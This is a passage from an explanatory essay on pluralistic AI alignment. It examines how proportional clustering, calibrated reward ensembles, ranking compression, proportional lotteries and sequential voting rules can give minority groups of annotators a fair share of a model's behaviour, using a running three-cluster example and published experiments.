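That guarantee is still loose. A quota-sized group could have no valid objection even if each member disagrees with their nearest reward function on 30% of pairs and another function would have cut this to 15% for all of them.

### How many centres does a group get?

In the three-cluster example with five centres, Greedy Capture opens one centre for A and one for B at radius zero. At radius 1, B's centre captures C's 14 members, and the algorithm stops with three centres unused. The developer can put those three anywhere without violating proportional fairness.

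Aziz, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Proportionally Representative Clustering*, consider this a serious flaw. In their example, 10,000 people are at position 0, 1,000 are at position 1, and there are 11 centres to place. Placing ten centres at 0 and one at 1 would be proportional. But placing one at 0 and ten at 1 also satisfies proportional fairness, because everyone has a centre at distance zero.

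Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the reward functions. If each user gets a model trained on the nearest one, a single centre at 0 serves all 10,000 people there perfectly. If the 11 functions vote on responses, 9% of the people have ten of the 11 votes. Weighting each function by the number of people nearest to it would correct the imbalance, but each group's share would then depend on the cluster weights rather than the number of centres.

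Aziz and colleagues propose a stronger standard, proportionally representative fairness (PRF). It applies to every group of at least ℓ × n/k people and every distance y. If at least ℓ possible centres lie within y of every member, at least ℓ of the chosen centres must lie within y of some member. In their example, the 10,000 people at position 0 are entitled to ten centres there.

Their algorithm combines Greedy Capture's growing circles with budgets like those in the Method of Equal Shares. As the circles grow, the people inside a centre's circle buy it together once they have enough money left between them. Anyone with money left over can help buy more centres, so the algorithm always fills all k places. It satisfies PRF and, for a finite list of possible centres, matches Greedy Capture's factor of 1 + √2.

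Suppose the possible centres in the three-cluster example are the three clusters' rankings, and that each ranking can fill several places. Each centre requires 20.

- At radius 0, A's members buy two centres and have 16 left. B's members buy one and have 10 left. C's members have 14, too little to buy any.
- At radius 1, B and C pool their 24 and buy a centre at either B's or C's ranking, which are tied.
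- At radius 2, everyone's remaining money adds up to exactly 20. If B and C paid for the previous centre in proportion to what they had, only B's ranking is close enough to everyone, so it gets the last place.

A has 56% of the annotators but only two of the five functions. All the other functions rank x last, so A loses every vote that involves x. This satisfies PRF because A's 2.8 quotas entitle it to only two centres. A quota slightly above 16.7, the Droop quota, would give A three centres and B one, with the last going to B's or C's ranking. A would then win every vote. Under either quota, C gets at most one function of its own, and that depends on a tie.

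### Justified representation at every distance

Kellerhals and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Fairness in Clustering*, connect these standards to approval voting. They choose a distance y, treat each person as approving every possible centre within y, and check whether the chosen centres satisfy justified representation (JR). If the centres pass for every y, they satisfy what the paper calls metric JR. A developer doesn't have to decide how much disagreement an annotator would tolerate, because the axiom has to hold at every distance.

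Researchers had previously studied several fairness standards for clustering separately. Kellerhals and Peters prove that metric JR alone achieves the best known guarantees for three of them:

- It implies (1 + √2)-proportional fairness.
- If people's own positions are available as centres, everyone has a centre within twice the distance to their n/k-th nearest person, counting themselves. For C's members, with five centres, this means a centre within 2.
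- No group of at least 2n/k people could cut its total distance to less than a quarter by switching to one unused centre.

Greedy Capture satisfies metric JR, so it provides all three guarantees. Only the second offers members of a very small group anything of their own, but the guaranteed distance grows as they become more isolated.

PRF is the metric version of proportional justified representation (PJR). Kellerhals and Peters recommend metric JR when people care only about their nearest centre, and the PJR version when several centres represent each person and have voting power. The metric version of extended justified representation (EJR) is stronger still, but in some cases no set of centres can satisfy it.

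### Checking clusters that already exist

Developers who prefer k-means can keep it and check the result for proportional fairness with Chen and colleagues' test. For each unused centre, the test calculates how many times closer each person is to it than to their current centre, sorts these ratios from largest to smallest, and takes the one in position n/k, rounded up. The largest of these values over all unused centres is the clustering's ρ. A random sample of people is enough to approximate ρ, and the sample size needed grows with roughly the cube of k but does not depend on the number of people.

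They compared k-means with their own methods on three standard datasets. On iris flower measurements, k-means always gave an exactly proportional result. On records of 768 diabetes patients it sometimes did not, while a method that repeatedly swaps centres always achieved a ρ below 1.01. On computer network traffic, which probably contains extreme outliers, k-means was three to four orders of magnitude worse than the swapping method on ρ, and the swapping method was worse by a similar factor on total squared distance. For any k up to 10, adding at most three centres was enough to do nearly as well on both measures. How often k-means fails on annotators therefore depends on whether their preferences contain similar outliers, and none of the three datasets contains preferences.

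Checking PRF is much harder, because a violation could involve any of a huge number of groups. *Check, Please* (He, Vollen and Elkind, 2026) proves that checking it is coNP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case. The paper also introduces a slightly stronger standard, mPJR+, in which a group needs only one unused centre near all its members to claim its full share. This is easier to check because the search can start from each unused centre in turn. Aziz and colleagues' algorithm satisfies mPJR+ too.

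A complete check of mPJR+ is still slow, so He and colleagues propose a shortcut. For each unused centre and each ℓ, it checks only the ℓ × n/k people closest to that centre. If they have fewer than ℓ chosen centres nearby, the clustering fails. On the line, k-means fails because the 80 people nearest to position 2 have only one centre nearby but are entitled to four. A clustering that passes satisfies mPJR+ for every group if the permitted distances are tripled.

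For PRISM's 1,500 annotators, with five centres and every annotator's reward function as a possible centre, the published running times imply that the shortcut would take roughly 35 million steps, ignoring constant factors. The complete check for small k by He and colleagues would take under a billion steps, and the general method more than 10 quadrillion.

He and colleagues tested the shortcut on simulated points in four to six groups, choosing five centres at random each time. Depending on the setting, 10.3% to 49.4% of the random choices passed the complete check and 10.5% to 54.4% passed the shortcut, so the shortcut caught most violations. The simulations had at most 100 people and two dimensions, and reward functions may vary along many more dimensions.

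### Applying this to annotators

To try these methods on existing data, an alignment team first needs a position for every annotator. Training a full reward model for each person would be expensive, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* notes that many personalisation methods instead learn a short list of numbers per person or retrain only part of a model. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that fits a few shared reward functions to everyone's comparisons and gives each annotator a set of weights on them. Each annotator's weighted combination can serve as both their position and a possible cluster centre. The team can run all the combinations on the same response pairs and measure the distance between any two as the share of pairs on which they disagree. It can then use these distances to choose centres or audit the clusters it already has.

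The distances are the weakest part. If a reward function's true rate of disagreement with an annotator is 30%, the rate observed over 19 comparisons, the median in PRISM, will fall between 21% and 37% only about two thirds of the time. Noise in people's choices also makes groups look more scattered than they are. Two annotators with identical preferences who each pick the better response 73% of the time will disagree on 39% of pairs, while two who pick it 95% of the time will disagree on fewer than 10%. PRF guarantees centres within a distance that depends on how tightly a group is packed, so people with mild preferences get a weaker guarantee than equally united people with strong ones.

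Fitting a function to each annotator reduces this noise, but the shared functions, like a shared layer, may miss what is distinctive about C. C's members would then appear close to annotators outside C, and the clusters would pass an audit even though they didn't represent C's members.

Another problem is that distances measured directly on the items two annotators have both judged can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Annotator A may agree completely with B on one set of items, and B with C on another, while A and C disagree about everything they both judged. The proof of the factor 1 + √2 relies on the triangle inequality. Aziz and colleagues point out that their algorithm's PRF guarantee does not, so PRF is the safer choice for such distances.

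The centres also have to be reward functions that a model can learn. Using annotators' own functions ensures that the centres exist, but each one is based on one person's few comparisons, and restricting the choice in this way can rule out proportional outcomes. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, study how to represent many people's rankings with a few. One of their standards requires, for example, that if half of the people rank an item in their top three, at least half of the chosen rankings do too. In one of their examples, four people rank six items and two rankings must represent them. Every pair of people shares some view that the other two reject, so choosing any two people's rankings leaves out a view shared by the other half of the group. Newly constructed rankings can always meet this standard.

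A developer can refit each centre to the combined comparisons of everyone assigned to it. This provides more data per function, but the refitted function is a compromise between those people and may match some of their preferences less closely than the original centre did. The guarantees apply to the original centres, so the developer has to repeat the audit with the refitted functions and fresh comparisons.

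## Can a few reward functions stand for everyone without clusters?

Refitting a centre to its members creates a compromise because every annotator must be assigned to a centre. Two recent methods skip this assignment and look for a small set of reward functions that reproduces patterns across all annotators' judgments, such as the share who prefer one response to another.

### Matching the split on every pair

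*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* starts with an ensemble of reward functions whose weights add up to 100%. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if its split on every pair of responses matches the annotators' split. If 56% of annotators prefer x to y, functions with 56% of the weight must score x higher. The calibration error is the squared gap between the two percentages, averaged over prompts and pairs. An error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points.

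The method doesn't need annotator IDs, but it needs several people to judge the same pair, since it is designed to match the percentage who chose each response. It therefore can't use PRISM or any dataset that keeps only the majority's choice.

In the three-cluster example, one function per cluster, weighted by size, is perfectly calibrated. So is a second ensemble:

| Ranking | Weight in the first ensemble | Weight in the second |
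|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 56% | 42% |
| x, z, y | – | 14% |
| y, z, x | 30% | 44% |
| z, y, x | 14% | – |

In both ensembles, 56% of the weight prefers x to y, 56% prefers x to z and 86% prefers y to z. But no function in the second ensemble ranks z, C's favourite, first. If a developer trained one model per function, pushed each hard towards the response its function ranks highest, and picked a model at random according to the weights, users would see z 14% of the time with the first ensemble and never with the second. Without IDs, the comparisons give no reason to prefer the first ensemble. The researchers acknowledge this limit. Asking people to choose among three or more responses would help, as it did in the tests by Chidambaram and colleagues.

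### How small can the ensemble be?

Giving every annotator's reward function equal weight would calibrate the ensemble perfectly, but it would require as many functions as there are annotators. For a single prompt with m responses, there is always a perfectly calibrated ensemble of at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions, which is four for three responses and 46 for ten. Finding such an ensemble is NP-hard, even for a developer who knows every percentage exactly.

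The problem is hard partly because some sets of percentages are impossible. No ranking can place a above b, b above c and c above a. Each ranking satisfies at most two of the three, so the three percentages can add up to at most 200%, and no population could be 70% in favour of each. With many responses, there are too many such restrictions to check. The researchers prove that a fast way to find calibrated ensembles would also solve a classic NP-hard problem, arranging the points of a network in a line so that as few arrows as possible point backwards.

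An approximate match requires few functions. Suppose a developer could draw k annotators at random and give their true reward functions equal weight. If a share p of all annotators prefers the first response in a pair, the expected squared gap between p and the share in the sample is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one set of k annotators must do as well as the average draw, so an error of ε requires at most 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up. However many annotators there are, 25 functions are enough for an error of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points, and 100 are enough to halve that gap to 5 points.

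A few reward functions can be enough partly because leaving out a small group adds little error. If an otherwise perfect ensemble leaves out a group and scales up everyone else's weight, the split on any pair changes by at most the group's share of annotators. The error is at most the square of that share, so leaving out 10% of annotators produces an error of no more than 0.01. In the example, dropping C and scaling A and B up to 65% and 35% produces an error of 0.012 if all three pairs are equally common. A random draw of 25 annotators would include nobody from a 1% group 78% of the time.

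### Pruning the outliers

The researchers also want to exclude reward functions that might assign high reward to behaviour most annotators would strongly reject. They give each function a disagreement score, the probability that it differs from a random annotator on a random pair. In the example, this score is 34% for A's function, 42% for B's and 66% for C's. A function is an outlier if its score exceeds β times the lowest possible score, plus a margin that grows with the ensemble's calibration error.

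Their theorem covers any β of 2 or more. Outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the ensemble's weight, and a developer can remove them while keeping the error below (√ε + 1/(β − 1))². The proof picks the function closest to the ensemble's overall split. That function's distance from the split equals its average disagreement with the ensemble's members, so members that disagree with it many times more than average can hold only a small share of the weight.

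The guaranteed error is small only when β is large. Starting from perfect calibration, it is 0.01 when β is 11 but 0.0625 when β is 5, which corresponds to a typical gap of 25 points.

The pruning procedure in the proof can also remove functions that are not outliers. It sorts the functions by their disagreement with the ensemble and removes those that disagree most, up to 1/(β − 1) of the total weight. With β = 8, it can remove up to 14.3%. C's function disagrees most and holds 14% of the weight, so it is removed, even though its score is less than twice the lowest possible score and it is not an outlier under the theorem. Removing only functions above the outlier threshold would keep C's function, but that requires knowing the lowest possible score, which can be hard to compute when there are many responses.

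Some minorities would fail even the narrower test. Suppose 10% of annotators disagree with the other 90% on every pair, and the members of each group agree with each other. The minority's reward function has a score of 90% and the majority's has a score of 10%, so if calibration is perfect, the minority's function is an outlier for any β below 9. If the majority were divided, its own score would be higher and the same minority would stand out less.

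The score also counts how often a function disagrees with people, regardless of the subject. A function that rewards insults on 2% of prompts and follows the majority elsewhere would pass, while one that represents people who consistently want more traditional answers might be pruned. Pruning therefore does not reliably separate dangerous views from unusual ones, and a developer worried about insults would do better to test for them directly.

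### Training an ensemble in stages

Since nobody observes annotators' true reward functions, the researchers build an ensemble one reward model at a time:

1. Fit a reward model to the percentage of annotators who chose each response.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's percentage from the annotators' percentage.
3. Fit another reward model to these differences.
4. Readjust all the weights to minimise the error, then return to step 2.

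In the three-cluster example, the first model ranks y above x, as the pooled model does. By itself, it implies that everyone prefers y to x, but only 44% do. The differences between the implied and actual preferences push the second model towards x.

The researchers tested this on four datasets, starting each reward model from Llama-3-8B, a small open language model. The last column of the table gives a minimum error for any single function. A single function puts all its weight on one side of each pair, so its error is at least the share of annotators in the minority.

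| Dataset | Pairs | Judgments per pair | Average majority | Error of one function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% | at least 0.14 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | at least 0.06 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | at least 0.07 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | at least 0.03 |

On all four, ensembles of two to four models had lower errors on new prompts than any single function could. Improvement levelled off at about six. (The judgments in PersonalLLM come from reward models, not people.)

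This is an easy benchmark, because a single function can only imply that all annotators agree. A pooled model's predicted probabilities would be a harder benchmark. In the three-cluster example, they are off by 12 percentage points on every pair, an error of about 0.014, while the best single function has an error of 0.136. Small samples of annotators also add noise. With four judgments per pair, even a perfectly calibrated ensemble could show an error of up to 0.06.

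To check that the models in an ensemble differed, the researchers had each one rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau ranged from −0.33 to 0.69 between models trained on MultiPref and from 0.22 to 0.50 between models trained on Reddit TL;DR. Distinct viewpoints would produce low agreement, but so would poorly trained models.

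The responses the models ranked highest suggest that the models differed only modestly. Asked to rank answers on whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five all chose cautious, neutral ones that varied mainly in tone and length. One language model had written all the candidates, so bolder answers may not have been available. Because the method ignores annotators' identities, the experiments could not show whether any group would recognise its own values in one of the models.

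### Compressing many rankings into a few

*Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, by Halpern and colleagues, sets guarantees that hold for every pair or every item instead of on average. The input is n people's complete rankings of the same items. The output is k rankings that all count equally, and some of them may be identical. The paper defines three standards, which apply for every whole number t:

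- Positional proportionality: if at least t × n/k people place an item in their top ℓ, at least t of the output rankings do too.
- Pairwise proportionality: if at least t × n/k people rank one item above another, at least t of the output rankings do too.
- Proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC): if at least t × n/k people have the same set of items at the top, in any order, at least t of the output rankings have that set at the top.

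Their four-voter example shows that none of these implies another. Two people rank three items in the order p, q, r, one ranks them q, r, p, and one ranks them r, p, q. Two rankings must represent all four people, so any two people who agree are entitled to one of those rankings.

| Output | Positional | Pairwise | PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, r, q and r, q, p | Yes | No | No |
| q, p, r and r, p, q | No | Yes | No |
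| p, q, r and q, p, r | No | No | Yes |

The first output ranks r above q in both rankings, although three of the four people prefer q. The second never puts p first, though half the people do. The third places r last in both rankings, though half the people have it in their top two. The pair of rankings (p, q, r) and (r, p, q) would satisfy all three standards.

With five output rankings in the three-cluster example, a group of 20 people has a claim to one. B and C form a solid coalition of 44 because they all rank y and z as their top two. PSC gives them two rankings with y and z on top, but neither ranking has to put z first. Both earlier divisions of five seats (3-1-1 and 3-2-0) satisfy all three standards. As with justified representation, C benefits from agreeing with B but has no claim of its own.

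Pairwise proportionality is stricter than pairwise calibration. For each pair, it requires the number of output rankings on each side to equal the exact proportional number, rounded up or down, so with k rankings the gap is always less than 1/k. With 25 rankings, every gap would be under 4 percentage points, whereas the best guarantee from the random draw is a typical gap of 10.

### Why solid coalitions can always have their share

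Halpern and colleagues prove that positional proportionality and PSC can each always be satisfied, and fast algorithms find an output for each. The proof for PSC turns each ranking into a path that starts at the empty set and adds one item at a time from the top down, so A's ranking passes through {x}, then {x, y}, then {x, y, z}. A ranking has a set of items at the top exactly when its path passes through that set. The task is therefore to find k paths that pass through each set often enough.

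Suppose k/n units of flow are sent along these paths for each person. In the three-cluster example, each person contributes 0.05 units, for a total of five. The set {x} receives 2.8 units from A's 56 members, and {y, z} receives 2.2 from B and C. PSC requires only the whole-number part of each figure, which is two paths through each set, so the flow already meets every requirement.

The flow consists of fractions, but by a standard theorem about networks, if a fractional flow meets a list of whole-number minimums, some flow in whole units also meets them, and its total is no larger than the fractional total rounded up. Here the whole-unit flow splits into five paths, each of which is a ranking.

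Choosing the paths one at a time can fail. In one example, three rankings must represent six people who each rank four items. Two sensible-looking paths leave two requirements unmet, one for the set {4} and one for {1, 2, 3}. The third path can't pass through both sets, because a path never drops an item. The flow calculation avoids this by handling all the requirements together.

A new path can also follow one person's ranking partway and then another's. PSC guarantees a coalition its shared top items, but the complete ranking that contains them may not match any one person's.

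### Why pairwise shares cannot always survive

Pairwise proportionality has no such guarantee. For any k ≥ 2 and n ≥ k + 2, Halpern and colleagues construct n rankings that no set of k rankings can represent. Their smallest case has four people, two output rankings and 24 items in four groups of six.

The items in each group are numbered 1 to 6. All four people rank 2 above 3, 4 above 5 and 6 above 1, so both outputs must do so. Two people rank 1 above 2, two rank 3 above 4 and two rank 5 above 6, so each of these three rankings must appear in at least one output. Everyone also ranks every even item in a group above every odd item in the next group, with the first group coming after the fourth.

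Each output must fail all three two-person requirements in at least one group. If an output met at least one of them in every group, it would rank an odd item above an even item in the first group, that even item above the chosen odd item in the second, and so on through the fourth group and back to the start. This would form a cycle, which a ranking cannot contain.

If the first output fails all three requirements in a group, the second output has to meet them all. Those three and the unanimous requirements would then force it to rank 1 above 2, 2 above 3, and so on up to 6 above 1, which is another circle. So no pair of rankings works.

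This kind of failure may be rare in practice. An exhaustive search found that for four people and two outputs, a solution always exists when there are at most seven items, and developers seldom ask anyone to rank more responses than that. If n is k or k + 1, any k of the people's own rankings form a solution.

Weakening the standard by doubling the number of people needed for each claim makes it achievable, but only because it becomes almost trivial. A developer could meet every claim without looking at the data by using any ranking for half of the outputs and its reverse for the other half. It is still unknown whether an output can always come within one ranking of each original claim.

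### When preferences line up

The impossibility does not hold for two kinds of preferences. Rankings are single-peaked if the items can be placed on a line so that each person has a favourite and likes items less the further they lie from it in either direction. Preferences about length could be like this, since someone who wants a short answer probably prefers a medium one to a long one. Halpern and colleagues give a fast algorithm for single-peaked rankings that satisfies all three standards at once, and its outputs are single-peaked on the same line.

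Rankings are single-crossing if the people, rather than the items, can be placed on a line so that the preference between any two items changes at most once along it. We can then choose people at evenly spaced places in the line. The people who prefer one item to another form an unbroken block, so if we choose five of 100 people, a block of 40 contains at least two of the five. This choice satisfies pairwise proportionality and PSC.

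The three-cluster example has both properties. If the annotators are lined up in the order A, B, C, those in places 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 are two from A, two from B and one from C. If the order is reversed, they are three from A, two from B and none from C. Both orders are valid, but the choice between them determines whether C has a ranking of its own and whether A holds a majority.

Preferences about language models may not fit either pattern. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people's values varied along two dimensions, and a single line cannot generally capture both. A line might work better for prompts where one feature, such as length, accounts for most of the disagreement.

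### Must the rankings belong to real annotators?

Except for the single-crossing result, these guarantees depend on being able to write new rankings. In the earlier example by Halpern and colleagues, with four people, six items and two outputs, no pair of the people's own rankings meets any of the three standards. The rankings differ only in which of items 3 and 4 comes first, which of 2 and 5 comes third, and which of 1 and 6 comes fifth.

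| Person | First | Third | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Any two people agree on one of the three questions (4, 5 and 6), so their two rankings leave out the other two people on that question. The first person's ranking and one that gives the opposite answers to all three questions would together represent everyone, but nobody holds those opposite views.

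These rankings are single-peaked, so the problem can arise even when preferences are orderly. If preferences are single-crossing, real people's rankings can satisfy pairwise proportionality and PSC, but another example, with 14 items, shows that positional proportionality can still be impossible.

The same problem can arise when developers represent each cluster by a typical member. *Metritocracy* (2025), which studies how to choose a few representative metrics from a larger set, keeps real rankings and relaxes the standard instead, requiring only that the share of chosen rankings with an item in the top r be within ε of the share in the full set. How much a small group could lose then depends on ε, as with calibration.

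Constructed rankings can match the annotators' split on every question and still combine answers in ways that no annotator would accept. This is a serious problem if each user gets a model trained on one of the k reward functions, but it matters little if the functions are only used to vote on responses one question at a time.

The same problem arises between prompts. The theory covers rankings of one list, and annotators don't compare responses to different prompts. A developer would have to compress each prompt's rankings separately, then decide which outputs to combine across prompts into each reward function. A reward function could end up with A's view on one prompt and C's on another, even if every prompt met all three standards. Keeping annotator IDs would help the developer choose combinations of views that real people hold.

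Annotators also rarely supply complete rankings, and Halpern and colleagues leave open what guarantees are possible with partial ones. Even complete rankings might not show what a person wants. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, question whether people can always answer comparisons decisively and whether their answers are enough to show how they want a system to behave. One person may judge by several conflicting priorities, so an even split need not mean two opposed camps.

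## Can a single model give each group its share?

Cluster C's reward function, with 14% of the weight in an ensemble, helps the cluster only if it changes what the model writes. Suppose a developer has one reward function for each of clusters A, B and C. Each time the model responds, it can pick one function at random, in proportion to the weights, and write the response that function scores highest. It can also show the highest-scoring response for each function side by side. Alternatively, the developer can route each user to a model trained for that user's cluster, or give different clusters priority on different prompts.

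*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, separates the goals behind the first three methods. Drawing at random serves "distributional" pluralism, in which responses appear as often as the corresponding views do in a reference population. Showing several answers serves "Overton" pluralism, which is measured by how many defensible positions the model covers. Routing serves "steerable" pluralism, in which the model follows an explicit condition, such as the user's group.

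The table gives each cluster's average reward in the three-cluster example, with a model that always writes the compromise response, y, for comparison.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always write y | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Draw a function by weight | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Show all three favourites and let the user pick | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Route each user to their cluster's model | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

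Showing several answers works as well as routing here, and the developer doesn't need to know who the user is. But users have to read three answers, and the method fails when the model has to act, because an agent can send an email only once. It also doesn't reflect the groups' proportions, since C's answer takes up as much space as A's.

### What a proportional lottery is worth

Voting theorists call the lottery random dictatorship, because one randomly drawn person's favourite becomes the outcome. In the example, the model writes x 56% of the time, y 30% and z 14%. C's expected reward is 0.56 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.14 × 0.5, or 0.13. The same calculation gives 0.81 for A and 0.564 for B.

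C gets exactly its share of the outputs and still does badly. Its members would get 0.20 if the model always wrote y, and 0.23 if it ignored the annotators and picked among the three responses with equal probability. Random dictatorship uses only first choices, and A's first choice, which is worth nothing to C, appears more than half the time. The rule suits a minority that cares only about its favourite, but a minority that would be fairly content with a compromise may do better under a rule designed to find one.

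A model can also match the population's overall frequencies while being wrong about every group in it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives a case in which a model's overall answers split 50–50, as the population's do, but its answers for each subgroup are off by 60 percentage points. This would happen if half the population favoured an option by 80 to 20, the other half opposed it by 80 to 20, and the model swapped the two halves' answers.

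*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) includes an example in which every fixed lottery gives people an average welfare of 1/2. A policy that knows each user's group and gives them that group's preferred response achieves an average of 1. So when people want different things for themselves, a lottery produces much less welfare than routing users by group could.

A lottery does keep responses varied over repeated use. Halpern and colleagues point out that this counters aligned models' tendency to recycle a few high-reward responses, which is valuable in creative work. A user who asks for ten story ideas may be glad to get some that only 14% of annotators would have ranked first.

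### Estimating shares from comparisons

Random dictatorship depends on the share of people who rank each response first, which pairwise comparisons do not determine. In the three-cluster example, the two calibrated ensembles matched the same pairwise percentages, but functions that ranked z first had 14% of the weight in one and none in the other. Kim and colleagues use a similar pair of populations to prove that no method based only on such percentages can always reproduce random dictatorship.

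Kim and colleagues therefore look for a method that comes close. They set four requirements:

- Monotonicity: moving a response up in someone's ranking never makes the model less likely to write it.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone ranks one response above another, the model writes it at least as often.
- Population-proportional alignment: each response's probability is at least a fraction α of the share of people who rank it first. The fraction can vary with the population but must be above zero.
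- Population-bounded manipulability: a group that misreports its preferences can't raise its favourite's probability above a limit that depends on the group's size. The limit reaches 100% only for a group that includes everyone.

Random dictatorship meets all four. RLHF without a penalty for drift meets only the first two, because it puts all the probability on one response.

Their method starts from each response's worst head-to-head result. In the example, this is 56% for x, 44% for y (against x) and 14% for z (against y). The share of people who rank a response first can't be higher than this, because anyone who ranks it first would choose it in every comparison.

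The model then writes the responses in proportion to these limits, which gives 49% for x, 39% for y and 12% for z. The limits add up to 114%, so every response gets at least 1/1.14, or 88%, of the share of people who rank it first. A developer can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons alone, without knowing that share. C's favourite appears slightly less often than under random dictatorship, but C's expected reward rises a little, to 0.14, because y appears more often.

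With two responses, the limits add up to 100% and the result is exactly proportional. The guarantee weakens with more responses. Suppose the population splits evenly on every pair of M responses. The safest choice is for the model to give each response equally often. But half the population may rank one response first while the other half ranks it last, and the first half's favourite gets only 2/M of its share. No method based on these pairwise percentages can guarantee more in every case, so with 20 responses the best possible guarantee is 10% of a group's share.

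### How much can a group gain by misreporting?

Kim and colleagues give an example in which 30% of people rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 1, 3, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 1 is the Borda winner. If the second group pretends to rank response 1 last, response 2 wins, and its probability under RLHF without a penalty rises from 0 to 100%. Under the new method, the same lie raises it from 36% to 45%, which is the group's share.

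This is because a group can lower its rivals' limits only so far. Each rival's limit stays at or above the share of people who honestly rank that rival first, so the rivals' limits add up to at least 100% minus the group's own share. In the three-cluster example, C could raise z from 12% to 14% by pretending to prefer x to y, but no lie could raise it above 14%.

The general bound is looser. A group with share w can never push its favourite above (1 + w)/2 of the outputs, which is 57% for a group of 14%. Under a tighter version, a group with less than half the population can't give its favourite a majority of the outputs if that favourite loses at least one head-to-head contest.

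### Trading shares for majority support

Proportionality conflicts with choosing a Condorcet winner. If 56% of people prefer one of two responses, a rule that always chooses Condorcet winners must choose that response every time, and the other 44% never get the one they prefer. Kim and colleagues add a setting that moves gradually from proportionality to choosing the Condorcet winner by multiplying each response's limit by an exponential of that limit. When the setting is 0, the method is unchanged. When it is 10, the example's probabilities become 81% for x, 19% for y and 0.3% for z, so C's share nearly vanishes long before the model becomes fully majoritarian.

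One experiment tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The film RLHF chose beat a random film in 78% of comparisons, but some groups' favourites had no chance of being chosen. The proportional method's choice won only 60% of comparisons, but every favourite got at least 49% of its group's share, on average over 50 runs. The comparisons alone would have guaranteed roughly 26%. When a single group misreported its preferences, its favourite gained 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF and 0.09 under the proportional method with a setting of 1.

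The language model results are less convincing. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on simulated preferences among ten colours and on two pairs of groups, each split 80 to 20. The table compares the proportional method with DPO. The share column shows α, which is calculated by dividing how often the model wrote each group's favourite by that group's size and taking the smallest result.

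| Task | Win rate, proportional | Win rate, DPO | Share, proportional | Share, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colour | 62% | 86% | 0.088 | 0.000 |
| Answers for schoolchildren or PhD students | 76% | 77% | 0.143 | 0.132 |
| Friendly or unfriendly answers | 84% | 85% | 0.501 | 0.379 |

In the colour task, picking evenly among the ten colours would have scored at least 0.1, so the trained model was less proportional than one that ignored the annotators. In the second task, if the under-served group was the 20% minority, the new method gave it about 2.9% of the responses instead of 2.6%. In the third, the share rose from 7.6% to 10%. GPT-4.1 classified the responses in the last two tasks, which the researchers acknowledge adds noise.

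### Taking turns across prompts

A group gains more from its share if it can prevail on the prompts it cares about most. Suppose C's members gain 0.5 from prevailing on each of 14 prompts and 0.05 on each of another 86. A lottery that lets C prevail on a random 14% of the 100 prompts gives them an expected total of 1.6. Letting C decide the 14 prompts it cares about most gives them 7.

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) studies how to divide a series of decisions fairly among voters. In each round, every voter approves some of the options and a rule picks one. If the rule always picks the most approved option, 51% of voters who approve the same options can win every round.

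They extend the axioms of justified representation to this setting. A group of 14% that agrees in every round has a claim to 14 of 100 decisions, and a smaller claim if it agrees only some of the time. If B and C, who together make up 44% of the annotators, agree on 50 of 100 prompts, they can claim 44% of those 50, or 22 decisions. The version based on PJR requires that 22 decisions each please at least one member of the group, while the one based on EJR requires that a single member approve 22 decisions. C, which was too small to claim anything in a five-seat ensemble, has a claim to one decision once there are eight.

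The three voting rules from committee elections carry over, but they need different information. Sequential Phragmén can be applied one round at a time and satisfies PJR. The Method of Equal Shares requires the number of rounds in advance and satisfies EJR for groups that agree in every round. Proportional approval voting (PAV) satisfies the full version of EJR, but requires everyone's preferences for all rounds before the first decision.

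Under Phragmén's rule, if each cluster approves only its own favourite, A wins the first prompt and B the second. A and C tie for the sixth, so C first wins on either the sixth or the seventh. After 100 prompts, A has won exactly 56, B 30 and C 14.

A trained language model answers each prompt without a record of which group won the previous ones. To use such a rule, a developer could apply it to a large set of training prompts and train the model on the winning responses. The model might then learn which kinds of prompt C wins, if there is a pattern, or average the responses into a new compromise. Approvals also don't show which wins matter most to a group, so the rule could give C its 14 decisions on prompts its members hardly care about.

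### The Moral Machine test

Chandak and colleagues tested their rules on the Moral Machine, a public dataset of judgments about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. Each respondent made only 13 comparisons, too few for an accurate individual model, so the researchers fitted one model for each of 197 countries. They generated 100 rounds of 100 options each, chosen to provoke disagreement, and each country's model approved the option it ranked highest in each round.

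For comparison, a combined model was trained on 100 responses from every country. Despite the balanced data, it made the same decision as simple approval voting in 84% of rounds instead of blending the countries' views. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly, and countries near the bottom, at the 25th percentile, approved more of the decisions.

This is useful evidence about pooled training because the countries had equal amounts of data, so their sizes can't explain the result. But the researchers chose options because they divided the countries. They also used fitted models as "voters" and did not check the models' preferences against what people in those countries would say about the new dilemmas.

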